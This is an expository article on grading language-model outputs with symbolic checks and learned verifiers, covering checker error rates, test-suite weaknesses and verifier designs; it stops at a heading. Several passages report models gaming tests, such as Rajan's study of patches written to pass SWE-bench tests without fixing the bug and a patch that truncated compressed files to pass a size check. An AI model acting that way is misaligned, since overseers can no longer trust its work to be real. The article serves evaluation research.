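# Symbolic Checks and Learned Verifiers for Grading Language-Model Outputs: What Each Can Verify

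## What is a symbolic check, what is a learned verifier, and what do they grade?

Grading a language model's output means deciding whether it has a property that a user or developer wants, such as a correct answer or a summary faithful to its source. A language model generates text in response to a prompt, and nothing in that process guarantees such properties. People can check a few outputs by hand, but developers who need verdicts on thousands or millions automate the work in one of two ways. They can write code that tests the output against a fixed rule, which is a symbolic check, or have a second model read and judge the output, which is a learned verifier. A symbolic check takes little compute and gives repeatable results, but it tests form. A learned verifier can respond to meaning, though its mistakes are harder to foresee. How much symbolic checks can verify therefore depends on how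 fully people can restate what they mean by a good answer as a rule.

Symbolic checks and learned verifiers can both be described as a function $V(x, y, y^*) \in \{0, 1\}$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the model's response and $y^*$ is a reference, such as an answer key or a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, uses this notation for a grader. Some graders don't need a reference. For example, a program that tests whether a response is under 200 words needs only the response.

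The verdict can also be more detailed than pass or fail. The graders in OpenAI's *Graders* documentation return a number from 0 to 1, which allows partial credit. *CompassVerifier* (2025) adds a third label, "invalid", for responses that break off, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer. Most of what follows needs only pass or fail, which makes errors easy to count.

Evaluators of agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps, must also choose what to grade. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. A grader that reads only the transcript has to rely on the agent's claim.

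### Three uses for a verdict

The most familiar use is scoring benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models. Current benchmarks use both kinds of grader. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 and HLE-Diamond. Terminal-Bench 4.0 runs a test suite to decide whether each computer task passes or fails. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 open-answer questions, uses a language model to decide whether each answer matches the reference.

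Verdicts also serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check of each response determines its reward, and training adjusts the model to increase that reward.

The remaining use is to grade a deployed model's answers before anyone receives them, so that software can hold back a bad answer or pick the best of several. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such a grader on five recorded attempts at each of 89 computer tasks. The grader ranked a passing attempt first, or tied for first, on 30 of the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed. It returns "not verified" when it has no reliable check to run.

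One program often does two of these jobs. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) points out that the checkers that reward a model for correct mathematics in training also produce its published accuracy figures. But an error on a benchmark misstates a score, while an error in training changes the model, and an error in a filter lets a bad answer through or withholds a good one.

### A small instance of each grader

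Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), comes with short examples of a symbolic check and a learned verifier. The symbolic check, in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, grades arithmetic. It takes the last number in the response and accepts the response if that number is within 1% of the target. For the question "What is 18 * 7?" the target is 126 and the margin is 1.26, so a response that ends in "126" passes, but so does one that ends in the wrong answer "127". The response "126 is the product of 18 and 7" is correct but fails, because its last number is 7. Anyone who reads the dozen lines of code can predict both mistakes.

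The learned verifier in UK AISI's *Model Grading* is a language model prompted with a template that contains the question, the response and a criterion, such as "The answer should name Paris as the capital of France." The template instructs the model to reason and then finish with a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect, which a line of code extracts from the reply. A symbolic check that looks for the word "Paris" anywhere in the response would accept "The capital is Lyon, not Paris", but a competent grading model should reject it. However, we can't read the grading model's rule as we can the symbolic check's, because everything that decides the verdict beyond the one-sentence criterion is in the model's weights.

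A learned verifier is either a general model prompted to grade or a model trained for the job. With both kinds, grades for borderline answers can change from run to run under most providers' default settings, as UK AISI warns, and setting the sampling randomness to zero reduces the variation but does not always remove it. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a judge that runs at zero randomness on fixed hardware, with almost deterministic results. This judge is still not a symbolic check. If it misreads a sentence, it will repeat the mistake on later runs, and its operators cannot find the mistake by inspecting a rule.

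In practice, the choice between code and a model judge depends on how many forms a good answer can take. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka uses code wherever correctness has a canonical form or an executable test, and adds a model judge where valid responses differ in content and presentation. Code is brittle when the form varies. For example, a rule-based checker may reject "180 minutes" because the reference is "3 hours" (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, *From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025). Careful specification can prevent many of these errors. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, grades nearly all its goals with code and uses a model judge for two that it classes as subjective. Its code and its judge agreed 99.87% of the time, though someone had to write a specification for every task.

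### Two distinctions

It is tempting to sort requirements into those that code can check and those that are matters of opinion. That runs two distinctions together.

The first distinction is between structural and semantic properties. A structural property, such as having fewer than 200 words, is one that a grader can check from the output's form, or from data extracted from the output, without interpreting what it says. A semantic property depends on what the output means, such as whether a summary contradicts its source article.

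The second distinction is between objective and subjective properties. A property is objective if there is a fact of the matter in a given context, so when two people disagree about it, at least one is wrong.

Suppose an argument says that every antibiotic on this ward needs a dose adjustment and this drug needs a dose adjustment, so this drug is an antibiotic. A reader has to understand the sentences to see that the last step doesn't follow, so whether a step follows is a semantic property. It is also an objective one, because a reader who thinks this step follows is wrong. Whether prose is beautiful is semantic too, but two people can disagree about it without either being wrong.

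*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) draws both distinctions, but other work treats them as one. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides instructions into logic constraints, such as containing a given keyword, and semantic constraints, such as having a positive tone, and calls the semantic ones "inherently subjective". That is fair for tone and style, less convincing for whether a paragraph is about science (another of the paper's examples), and false for logical validity.

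The mix-up matters because an error rate requires correct answers to compare against. If every semantic property were subjective, a disagreement between a learned verifier and an expert would only be a difference in taste, and there would be no error rate to report. An objective property has a correct answer even when it is hard to judge, as when mathematicians argue for months over whether a long proof is valid.

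The fourth combination, structural and subjective, is more or less empty, because a rule that code can apply has a definite answer. Opinion matters earlier, when someone chooses the rule, such as a 200-word limit.

### Counting a grader's errors

A grader produces a false positive when it accepts an output that lacks the intended property, and a false negative when it rejects an output that has it. It can also crash or run out of time and return nothing. For example, a symbolic check may crash on a correct answer because its parser cannot handle the notation.

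| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Rejected | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| No verdict | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Coverage is the share of answers that received a verdict, here 90 of 100. Among those 90, the false-positive rate is 2 of 40 wrong answers, or 5%, and the false-negative rate is 10 of 50 correct answers, or 20%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, 40 of 42, or about 95%. Recall is the share of correct answers that are accepted, 40 of 50, or 80%, which is always one minus the false-negative rate. Huang and colleagues found that widely used rule-based checkers for mathematics had precision above 99% but average recall of only 86%.

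Counting crashes as rejections would lower recall in the table to 40 of 60, or 67%, and would hide the cause. Xin rewrote correct answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning and ran the rewrites through four checkers. One checker returned a verdict on 87.3% of them and accepted all of those. Another returned a verdict on every rewrite and accepted 95.2%. A single failure rate would not show that the first checker needs a better parser and the second needs a better rule for equivalence.

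Evaluators also have to decide which model is at fault when a text is unreadable. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* counts a response that ignores the required format as wrong, because the graded model produced it, but records no score when a grading model's verdict is unreadable.

A grader can reach high precision more easily if it is allowed to decline. *Theoria* (2026) describes a verifier that either certifies an answer or declines to. It certified 105 of 185 answers to exam questions (57% coverage), and 96 of those 105 matched the answer key (91% precision). Of the answers it declined to certify, 42.5% were wrong, so more than half were right.

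Precision has another peculiarity: it depends on the answers as well as on the grader. Write $\pi$ for the share of judged answers that are correct, $\rho^+$ for the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ for the false-negative rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-\rho^-)}{\pi(1-\rho^-) + (1-\pi)\rho^+}.$$

With the error rates from the table, precision drops from 95% to 64% for a weak model that is right only 10% of the time. The grader is the same, but many more of the answers it grades are wrong, so it has more chances to accept a wrong one.

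All these figures depend on what counts as correct. Accepting a right answer reached through faulty reasoning is a true positive if the grader is meant to check the final answer but, as Gupta and Joshi note, a false positive if it is meant to check the reasoning. They also find that which way a grader tends to err depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is code or a model. Answer checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while test suites for programs mostly err by accepting wrong ones, although both are symbolic checks.

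### A hospital assistant with seven requirements

A single example will serve from here on. A clinician asks a hospital's assistant what to give a patient who weighs 62 kg. The assistant has a few documents to work from, among them a treatment guideline and the patient's laboratory results, and it replies with data in JSON, a text format with named fields:

```json
{
  "drug": "Drug A",
  "weight_kg": 62,
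  "rate_mg_per_kg": 15,
  "dose_mg": 930,
  "findings": [
    {"text": "Kidney function is normal.", "source": "lab-2"}
  ],
  "recommendation": "Give the full dose of Drug A."
}
```

The hospital wants the answer to meet seven requirements:

1. It parses against a JSON schema, which lists the fields and the type of each.
2. It names a drug on the hospital's list.
3. It gives a dose equal to weight times rate.
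4. It cites a supplied document for every factual sentence.
5. The passages it cites support those sentences.
6. Its recommendation follows from the findings.
7. It is clear to its reader.

A parser can check requirement 1 without any medical knowledge. If the dose field contains the text "930 mg" where the schema requires a number, the answer fails. Requirement 2 can be checked by looking up the drug in the list, but if the list contains only generic names, this check rejects the right drug when the answer uses its brand name.

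Requirement 3 is arithmetic, since 62 kg at 15 mg/kg is 930 mg. The hospital still has to decide how much rounding to allow. An exact comparison rejects a dose rounded to 925 mg, while the 1% margin from the Inspect example would accept anything from 920.7 to 939.3 mg. Neither comparison would detect a wrong weight, so 930 mg would still pass if the patient actually weighed 82 kg.

For requirement 4, code can test whether each entry under "findings" names a document that the assistant received. But the requirement covers every factual sentence, and the recommendation field may contain some as well. Distinguishing a factual claim, such as "Patients tolerate this drug well," from a request, such as "Call me if anything changes," requires understanding what the sentences mean.

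Requirement 5 is semantic and objective, and checking it consists entirely of reading. Suppose the document "lab-2" records normal kidney function in March and a steep decline since. The citation exists, so it meets requirement 4, but the document does not support the sentence that cites it.

The same is true of requirement 6, once the hospital has chosen which clinical guidance the reasoning should apply. An answer could report normal kidney function and an allergy to Drug A, cite both findings correctly, and still recommend the full dose.

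Requirement 7 is partly subjective, because a specialist and a first-year doctor may disagree about what is clear without either being wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) criticizes a rubric, or set of written grading criteria, that gives ten points if "the summary is clear and sufficiently detailed". It prefers an explicit rule, such as counting a text as clear if it defines the term and gives one example. Graders with that rule will agree more often, but an answer could satisfy it and still confuse a doctor at the end of a night shift.

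Few people would use a language model to check requirement 1 or a parser to check requirement 7. The choice is less obvious for the requirements in between, and depends on whether the hospital can define "factual", "supports" and "follows" precisely enough for code to apply, and on what else it can require the assistant to provide with its answer.

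## Which properties can a symbolic check decide, and how does it err?

Code can apply any definition that a programmer can write as a procedure. Suppose the hospital's assistant had replied in a sentence instead of JSON: "Give 0.93 g of Drug A, at 15 mg per kg." A symbolic check of the dose would first extract a candidate answer from the text, then normalise it, or convert it to a standard form such as milligrams. Finally, it would test a predicate, a true-or-false condition such as "within 1% of 930 mg".

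A mistake at any step can change the verdict. The Inspect scorer's rule of taking the last number would extract 15 and reject a correct dose. Taking the first number gives 0.93, which also fails unless the code converts grams to milligrams. Even if the code gets 930 mg, whether a slightly different dose passes depends on the 1% tolerance someone chose.

These choices affect published results. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points. Xin put "The answer is" in front of correct answers and gave them to three checkers, which accepted 28%, 40% and 49% of them. Many benchmarks ask models to box the final answer using LaTeX, a mathematical typesetting language. One of the three checkers accepted 75% of correct boxed answers and another accepted none. Xin doesn't call these differences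 bugs, because each checker behaves as its designers intended, but nobody had documented them.

### Rules about format, length and keywords

Checking some instructions requires hardly any extraction, because they concern the form of the whole reply. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, listed 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check, such as writing at least 400 words, using no commas or mentioning a keyword three times. Their benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each with one to three such instructions.

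Even these checks produce false negatives. One instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold has complied, but the asterisks that mark bold text break an exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a second, looser score. Their code checks eight versions of each reply: the original, and seven made by removing the bold and italic markers, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. It accepts the reply if any version passes.

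The loose rule accepts the email about the cake, but it also accepts some replies that broke their instructions. If the limit is 100 words, a reply with a 20-word opening line and a 90-word body is 10 words too long, so it fails the strict rule, but it passes the loose one. In 2023, GPT-4 satisfied 76.9% of prompts under the strict rule and 79.3% under the loose one, and its true score was probably between the two.

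None of these properties is hard to compute. A reply is a finite string, so a program that counts its words or commas always finishes. In principle, computability sets no limit on checking texts below a fixed length. There are finitely many texts of up to 10,000 characters, so a table could list each one with the correct verdict on any objective property, including whether its argument is valid. Nobody could write that table, so in practice a symbolic check requires a rule that agrees with the intended property and is short enough for someone to find and write.

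Even ordinary grammatical terms can be hard to turn into a rule. A program that counts sentences by counting full stops will find three in "Dr. Lee left at 5 p.m." IFBench, a later benchmark introduced in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), includes an instruction to keep a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences. Counting question marks would misclassify "You took both tablets?", which is a declarative sentence used as a question. Pyatkin and colleagues kept only constraints that they could easily pair with a Python function, which is sensible for a benchmark but excludes the requests for which a rule is hardest to write.

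IFBench has 58 kinds of constraint that IFEval lacks, across 300 prompts. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval's small set of rules. Even when a rule check reliably shows that a reply followed one instruction, it can be poor evidence that the model will follow a different one.

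A reply can also satisfy every rule and still be useless. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires fewer than 487 words. The check only counts words, so a short enough reply passes whatever name it gives. Sometimes the rule conflicts with the task, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' example of a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. Code can confirm that no word repeats, but a recipe written that way is unlikely to be very useful.

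In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) try to close both gaps with 784 document-drafting tasks. They attach most constraints to a particular section. For example, they can require section 2.1 to be in French, whereas a rule that looks for a French paragraph anywhere in the document would accept one in the wrong place. They also require sections to cover particular content, which a language model judges. Its verdicts reached an F1 score of 0.73 against human labels (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), so the judge's errors affect part of the total score.

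Scores depended strongly on the scope of a constraint. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when constraints applied to single sections and 0.71 when they applied to the whole reply. Among nine models, it ranked first on the sectioned tasks and fifth on the others.

Data formats allow stricter checks than prose does. IFEval's rule for JSON requires only that the whole reply parse as JSON. A schema can also require that the hospital's "weight_kg" field contain a positive number, or that "drug" contain one of forty listed names. Standard JSON Schema cannot state that one field equals the product of two others, so checking the dose calculation takes a line of ordinary code.

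### Comparing an answer with a reference

When a question has a reference answer, a symbolic check tests whether the model's answer is equivalent to it. The crudest check compares strings after removing spaces and standardising notation. A numeric check converts both answers to numbers and allows a small difference. An algebraic check subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the result to zero. For example, it accepts $x^2+2x+1$ when the reference answer is $(x+1)^2$.

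A checker can always decide whether two polynomials are equal by expanding the brackets. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide equality for a wider class of expressions that includes sines, exponentials and absolute values. Checkers therefore need a time limit, which was five seconds in the audit that follows.

To measure how often such checkers reject correct answers without having anyone judge the answers, Xin applied 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them created for the audit and the rest taken from existing datasets. Many of the transformations, such as adding a full stop or swapping one LaTeX fraction command for another, preserve the mathematical meaning by construction. A checker that accepts $\tfrac{1}{2}$ but rejects the same fraction with a full stop after it has clearly produced a false negative. Other transformations, such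 as adding 1 to a number, change the meaning, and any checker that accepts the result has produced a false positive.

The audit collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. One is a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project. Another is a cascade that tries an exact string match, then a numeric comparison, then algebra with the Python library SymPy. The other two are configurations of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library, one set to read LaTeX and one to read plain expressions. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of input within its stated scope.

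| Checker | Gave a verdict | Accepted, of inputs it claims to handle | Accepted, of all 31,266 equivalent rewrites | Share of failures due to whitespace and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 100% | 95.2% | about 87% | 50.3% |
| SymPy cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 100% | 79.9% | 79.9% | 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 100% | 53.8% | about 42% | 74.1% |

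The inputs behind the range from 53.8% to 95.2% differ somewhat, although Xin describes them as identical. Sets and unreduced fractions are outside the string normaliser's stated scope, and it rejected all of them. If those rejections count against it, as they would for a user whose correct answer was a set, its acceptance rate falls to about 87% and its lead over the cascade disappears. (The fourth column follows from Xin's counts for each kind of input.) Leaving out the 2,000 made-up answers changes the range to 57.5% to 88.3% and also puts the cascade slightly ahead.

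An earlier guide from Hugging Face reported that a standard checker accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed the failures to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. But in Xin's audit, most failures of both Math-Verify configurations came from whitespace and punctuation, which a few lines of clean-up code could handle. The cascade's failures, by contrast, were all crashes, and about half came from unreduced fractions.

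The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent rewrites, so a benchmark score means little unless its publisher states which configuration produced it. But the audit doesn't measure how many marks real models lose, because models do not add stray full stops and line breaks as often as Xin's transformations did.

The cascade's one kind of false positive shows how a reasonable rule can go wrong. Its numeric step uses a relative tolerance of 0.0001, so an answer may differ from the reference by up to 0.0001 times the reference. Suppose the reference is 10,000 and a model answers 10,001:

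$$|10{,}001 - 10{,}000| = 1, \qquad 0.0001 \times 10{,}000 = 1.$$

The checker accepts a wrong answer if it differs from the reference by no more than the allowance, which grows with the reference. If the reference is 5,000, the allowance is 0.5 and the checker rejects 5,001. If the reference is 250,000, the allowance is 25 and the checker accepts 50 wrong whole numbers. In Xin's data, the cascade accepted none of the 1,081 off-by-one answers when the reference was below 10,000, and all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

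A relative tolerance suits measurements, where an error of one metre in ten kilometres usually doesn't matter, but not counts. If the question is how many ways a club can choose its officers, and the answer is 10,000, then 10,001 is wrong. The numbers alone don't show whether they are measurements or counts, so the person who writes the check has to know which kind of answer the question requires.

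Studies of real model answers agree with Xin that symbolic checks usually err by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues' figures for mathematics, precision above 99% and recall near 86%, are typical. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct, most often with differences in language, formatting or notation. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, ran three rule-based checkers on 750 answers to problems whose answers are hard to compare. Precision was between 96% and 100%, while recall was 10%, 39% and 68%. The problem set's makers had picked half the problems because they tend to produce false negatives, so these figures show roughly how low recall can fall.

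A symbolic check is more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one, because correct answers can take many forms and the check fails on those its author did not foresee. A wrong answer passes only if it matches the reference after normalising, which is rare unless the rule allows a margin.

### Programs and Rice's theorem

A program is also a finite text, and code can check its form. A parser turns source code into a syntax tree, whose nodes are loops, assignments, function calls and so on. If a programming exercise forbids recursion, a check can search the tree for any function that contains a call to itself. Unlike a text search, it won't match a function's name in a comment. It will miss two functions that call each other unless someone extends the rule. It will also reject a function whose call to itself is in a branch that never runs. Avoiding that error would require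 determining what the program does when it runs.

Some properties of a program depend only on what it computes, not on how its code is written. By Rice's theorem, published in 1953, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

If an algorithm could always determine whether a program sorts lists correctly, we could use it to determine whether any program P finishes. We would write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts a list by a method known to work. The new program sorts correctly if P finishes, and never reaches the sorting if P runs forever. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it finishes, so no algorithm can determine for every program whether it sorts correctly.

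Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works on every program, but it doesn't make any particular program uncheckable. Someone may well be able to prove that one sorting function is correct, and a proof checker such as Lean can then confirm the proof. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, observe that formal verification is hard enough within one domain, let alone for arbitrary programs, and that coding benchmarks rely on tests instead.

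A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. With a time limit, it always gives a verdict, which is usually reliable for that input, but it leaves every other input unchecked. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take almost 600 years. Test authors also do not normally draw inputs at random from what users will enter, so passing ten out of ten tests does not provide an estimate of how often the program works.

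### Short programs

Liu and colleagues show how easily a wrong program can pass its tests. One task in HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python exercises, asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's solution sorted the common elements and then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order. It passed the original tests because Python happens to return the set of 2, 3 and 4 in ascending order. It failed a new test with the numbers 1, 6 and 8 because Python returns that set with the 8 first.

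To find such cases, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write some difficult inputs for each exercise, then varied them automatically, for instance by changing a number by one or repeating an item in a list. They ran a reference solution on each input to get the expected output. The added tests raised the average number per exercise from 9.6 to 764. Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass rate was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests outscored it on the extended ones.

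MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, has only 3.1 tests per task, against 105.4 in its extended version. Gupta and Joshi cite a false-positive figure of 15.30% for the original tests on one small model's programs, measured against the extended tests. But the extended tests are sometimes wrong too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined 2,821 cases from training runs in which a program passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. Zhang could confirm that the code was wrong in 47.57% of them (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). The rest include programs that failed because of faults in the extended tests.

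Zhang also stresses that these errors persist. A wrong program that passes a weak test suite once will pass it every time, so rerunning the suite cannot reveal the mistake.

### Repairs to real software and final states

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model submits a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code, and the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix decide whether it passes. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of 49 tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the developers' fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 the figure was 57.8%. (Gupta and Joshi quote 28.5%, from before Rajan excluded three tasks on which only the true fix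 had passed.)

A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix is not always wrong, since those fixes often include choices that nobody asked for. The rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8% when only differences on inputs described in the bug report are counted. The attacker also saw part of the developers' fix, which an ordinary model would not see. Rajan's figures therefore describe what can pass the tests when a capable model is deliberately trying to get wrong patches through.

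*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead examined ordinary attempts that had passed. A model reads a passing patch, looks for a requirement the patch may have missed, and writes a test for that requirement. The method keeps the test only if the reference solution passes it, and a second model then decides whether the task description requires the tested behaviour. By this standard, 7.6% of 805 passing attempts on SWE-bench Verified violated the task, as did 34.4% of 4,487 across five benchmarks.

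Some of these violations are honest oversights. One task was to add reversed list assignment to a programming language. The submitted code copied elements one at a time, which works when the values come from a separate list. But if a program assigns the list [1, 2, 3] to itself in reverse, the code overwrites the 3 with the 1 before reading it, and the result is [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1]. The official tests missed this bug because they only used separate lists.

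Another violation, which looks less accidental, occurred in a task that required compressed snapshots of a program's memory. The test checked only a proxy property, that the compressed file was smaller than a baseline, and never tried to decompress the file. The submitted code cut off the end of the file whenever it was too long, so the file passed the test but was no longer valid compressed data.

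The two audits produced very different results for DeepSWE, a benchmark whose makers wrote its tests by hand to avoid weak ones. Yao and colleagues refuted 43.5% of passing attempts, while Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from the leaderboard and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The audits covered different models and attempts, but both found many patches that departed from the reference.

Of Rajan's 1,344 patches, 542 (40%) behaved differently on a requirement that the task states. Two models both classified 47 of those as wrong. A stricter review by a model kept 12 as wrong, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan treats the 12 as a lower bound. Most of the gap between the audits therefore seems to come from deciding which differences count as violations. This requires interpreting the task description, and both audits used language models to do it.

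Other benchmarks grade the state of a computer after an agent has used it, such as the files on its disk or the records in a database. These checks, too, can miss errors in whatever they don't examine. A check that a flight reservation exists will pass an agent that made the reservation but cancelled the customer's hotel, unless the check also compares the rest of the database.

Careful authors can write strong checks of this kind. Rajan corrupted the reference outputs for 40 scientific computing tasks in known ways, such as by adding noise or shuffling rows, and ran them through the tasks' graders. Thirty-five graders accepted nothing that was clearly wrong. One of the other five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted tables in which "not a number" values had replaced the locations of the optimum.

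### Which way the errors run

A check rejects correct work when its rule adds a condition to the requirement, and accepts wrong work when its rule omits one. Answer matching usually errs by rejecting correct answers, because it accepts only notation that its author foresaw. Tests and other checks of a proxy property usually err by accepting wrong work, because they leave out most of the behaviour that matters.

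The evidence is strong for answer matching and more mixed for tests. Yao and colleagues assume that a benchmark's tests check only behaviour that the task description requires. If that were always true, tests could accept wrong programs but never reject right ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives good reason to doubt this assumption. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and 59.4% of those tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

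In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of one particular implementation. For example, one suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested. For example, one task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a fix for three.

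OpenAI chose hard tasks, which are likely to have more unfair tests, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. Even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It later withdrew that endorsement after finding faults in roughly 30% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The tests in both benchmarks come from real projects, whose developers wrote them to check their own code, not to grade code written by others.

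Language models can easily write more tests for a suite that accepts wrong code, but those tests often reject correct code. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, for tests that would block known wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that produced a pass or fail result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the developers' own fix. Some had ordinary bugs, such as a wrong import path, and some asserted the opposite of a function's documented behavior.

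Running each new test on the reference solution catches these, but it doesn't catch tests that every patch passes. Rajan examined tests that had survived this filter and that a model judge had endorsed. Execution could settle 42 of them, and 16 of those also passed on the wrong patch. Running each test on both the reference solution and the wrong patch catches this fault too, and Rajan used this procedure to get working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public training dataset. The procedure needs a trusted solution and a known wrong one, and someone with a new request usually has neither.

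## How does a learned verifier come to judge meaning?

Requirement 5 for the hospital's assistant is that the cited passages support the sentences citing them. Nobody knows how to write this check as a procedure. For example, the decisive line in the document "lab-2" might be "eGFR 34, down from 92 in March", and a grader then has to know that eGFR measures kidney function and that 34 is low. A language model has been trained on many sentences of this kind, so it can often make the connection without anyone writing a rule for it.

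All learned verifiers draw on that ability. They differ in what the model reads, what it returns, and what its developers trained it on.

| Design | Reads | Returns | Extra training for grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted general model | Task, output, criterion | Text that ends in a verdict | None |
| Discriminative verifier | Task, output | A score | Outputs labelled right or wrong |
| Generative verifier | Task, output | Reasoning, then a verdict | Labelled outputs, often with written critiques |
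| Process reward model | Task, solution split into steps | A verdict on each step | Solutions with labelled steps |
| Rubric judge | Task, output, list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion | Usually none |

The designs overlap. A process reward model can be discriminative or generative, and a rubric judge is usually a prompted general model.

### From a prompt to a trained grader

A prompted model needs no labelled data, and its developers can change the criterion by editing a sentence. But general models can be poor at checking long chains of reasoning without training for it. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prompted open reasoning models to check mathematical solutions step by step. Changing a few words of the instruction could change the F1 score by 3 or 4 points. Many replies had no usable verdict because the model tried to solve the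 problem itself or repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Before training, the verifier in *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) gave almost everything a high score. These models are now old, and newer ones probably fail to give a usable verdict less often.

A discriminative verifier returns only a number. Its developers take a language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, and train it on labelled outputs. In the version that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) describe in *Generative Verifiers*, the score $r$ is between 0 and 1. The training loss is $-\ln r$ for a correct solution and $-\ln(1-r)$ for a wrong one. The loss for a wrong solution is therefore 6.9 if the model scores it 0.999, but about 0.1 if the model scores it 0.1. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

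The training labels often come from a symbolic check. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, collected ten solutions to each of 32,000 mathematics problems and graded the final answers with Math-Verify, the library that rejected many correct answers in Xin's audit. They trained a small model to score the accepted solutions above the rejected ones. If Math-Verify rejected a correct answer because of its notation, the training pushed the verifier to score that solution low. The labels covered only the final answer, so a solution that reached the right answer by luck counted as correct.

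A generative verifier keeps the model's ability to write. Zhang and colleagues trained one to write a critique and then answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 critiques. In one example, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for buying both. The solution being graded applies the discount to $10 for the pair instead of $10 each, so it counts $8 for both and gives Tim's savings as $42 instead of $34. The discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the correct price for the pair, $16, and gave the solution 0.0015.

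Writing out reasoning takes extra computation. Montgomery and colleagues' discriminative verifier checked 32 solutions to a competition problem using about 2% of the computation it took to generate them. Heimdall, a generative verifier, used about 76 times as much as the discriminative one, which is more than it took to generate the solutions. However, Heimdall also has about 21 times as many parameters, so the written reasoning accounts for only a factor of three or four.

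A learned verifier may reach its verdict before it produces the text that appears to explain it. Gong and Chen (2026), in *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, studied a small verifier that lists unsupported claims in a coding agent's report. It first chooses whether to leave the list empty, so its verdict is fixed before it locates any errors. Stopping the verifier after that choice reduced computation by about 85% and left the F1 score almost unchanged (83.43 against 83.41). The list can still help a user find the errors.

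### Grading step by step

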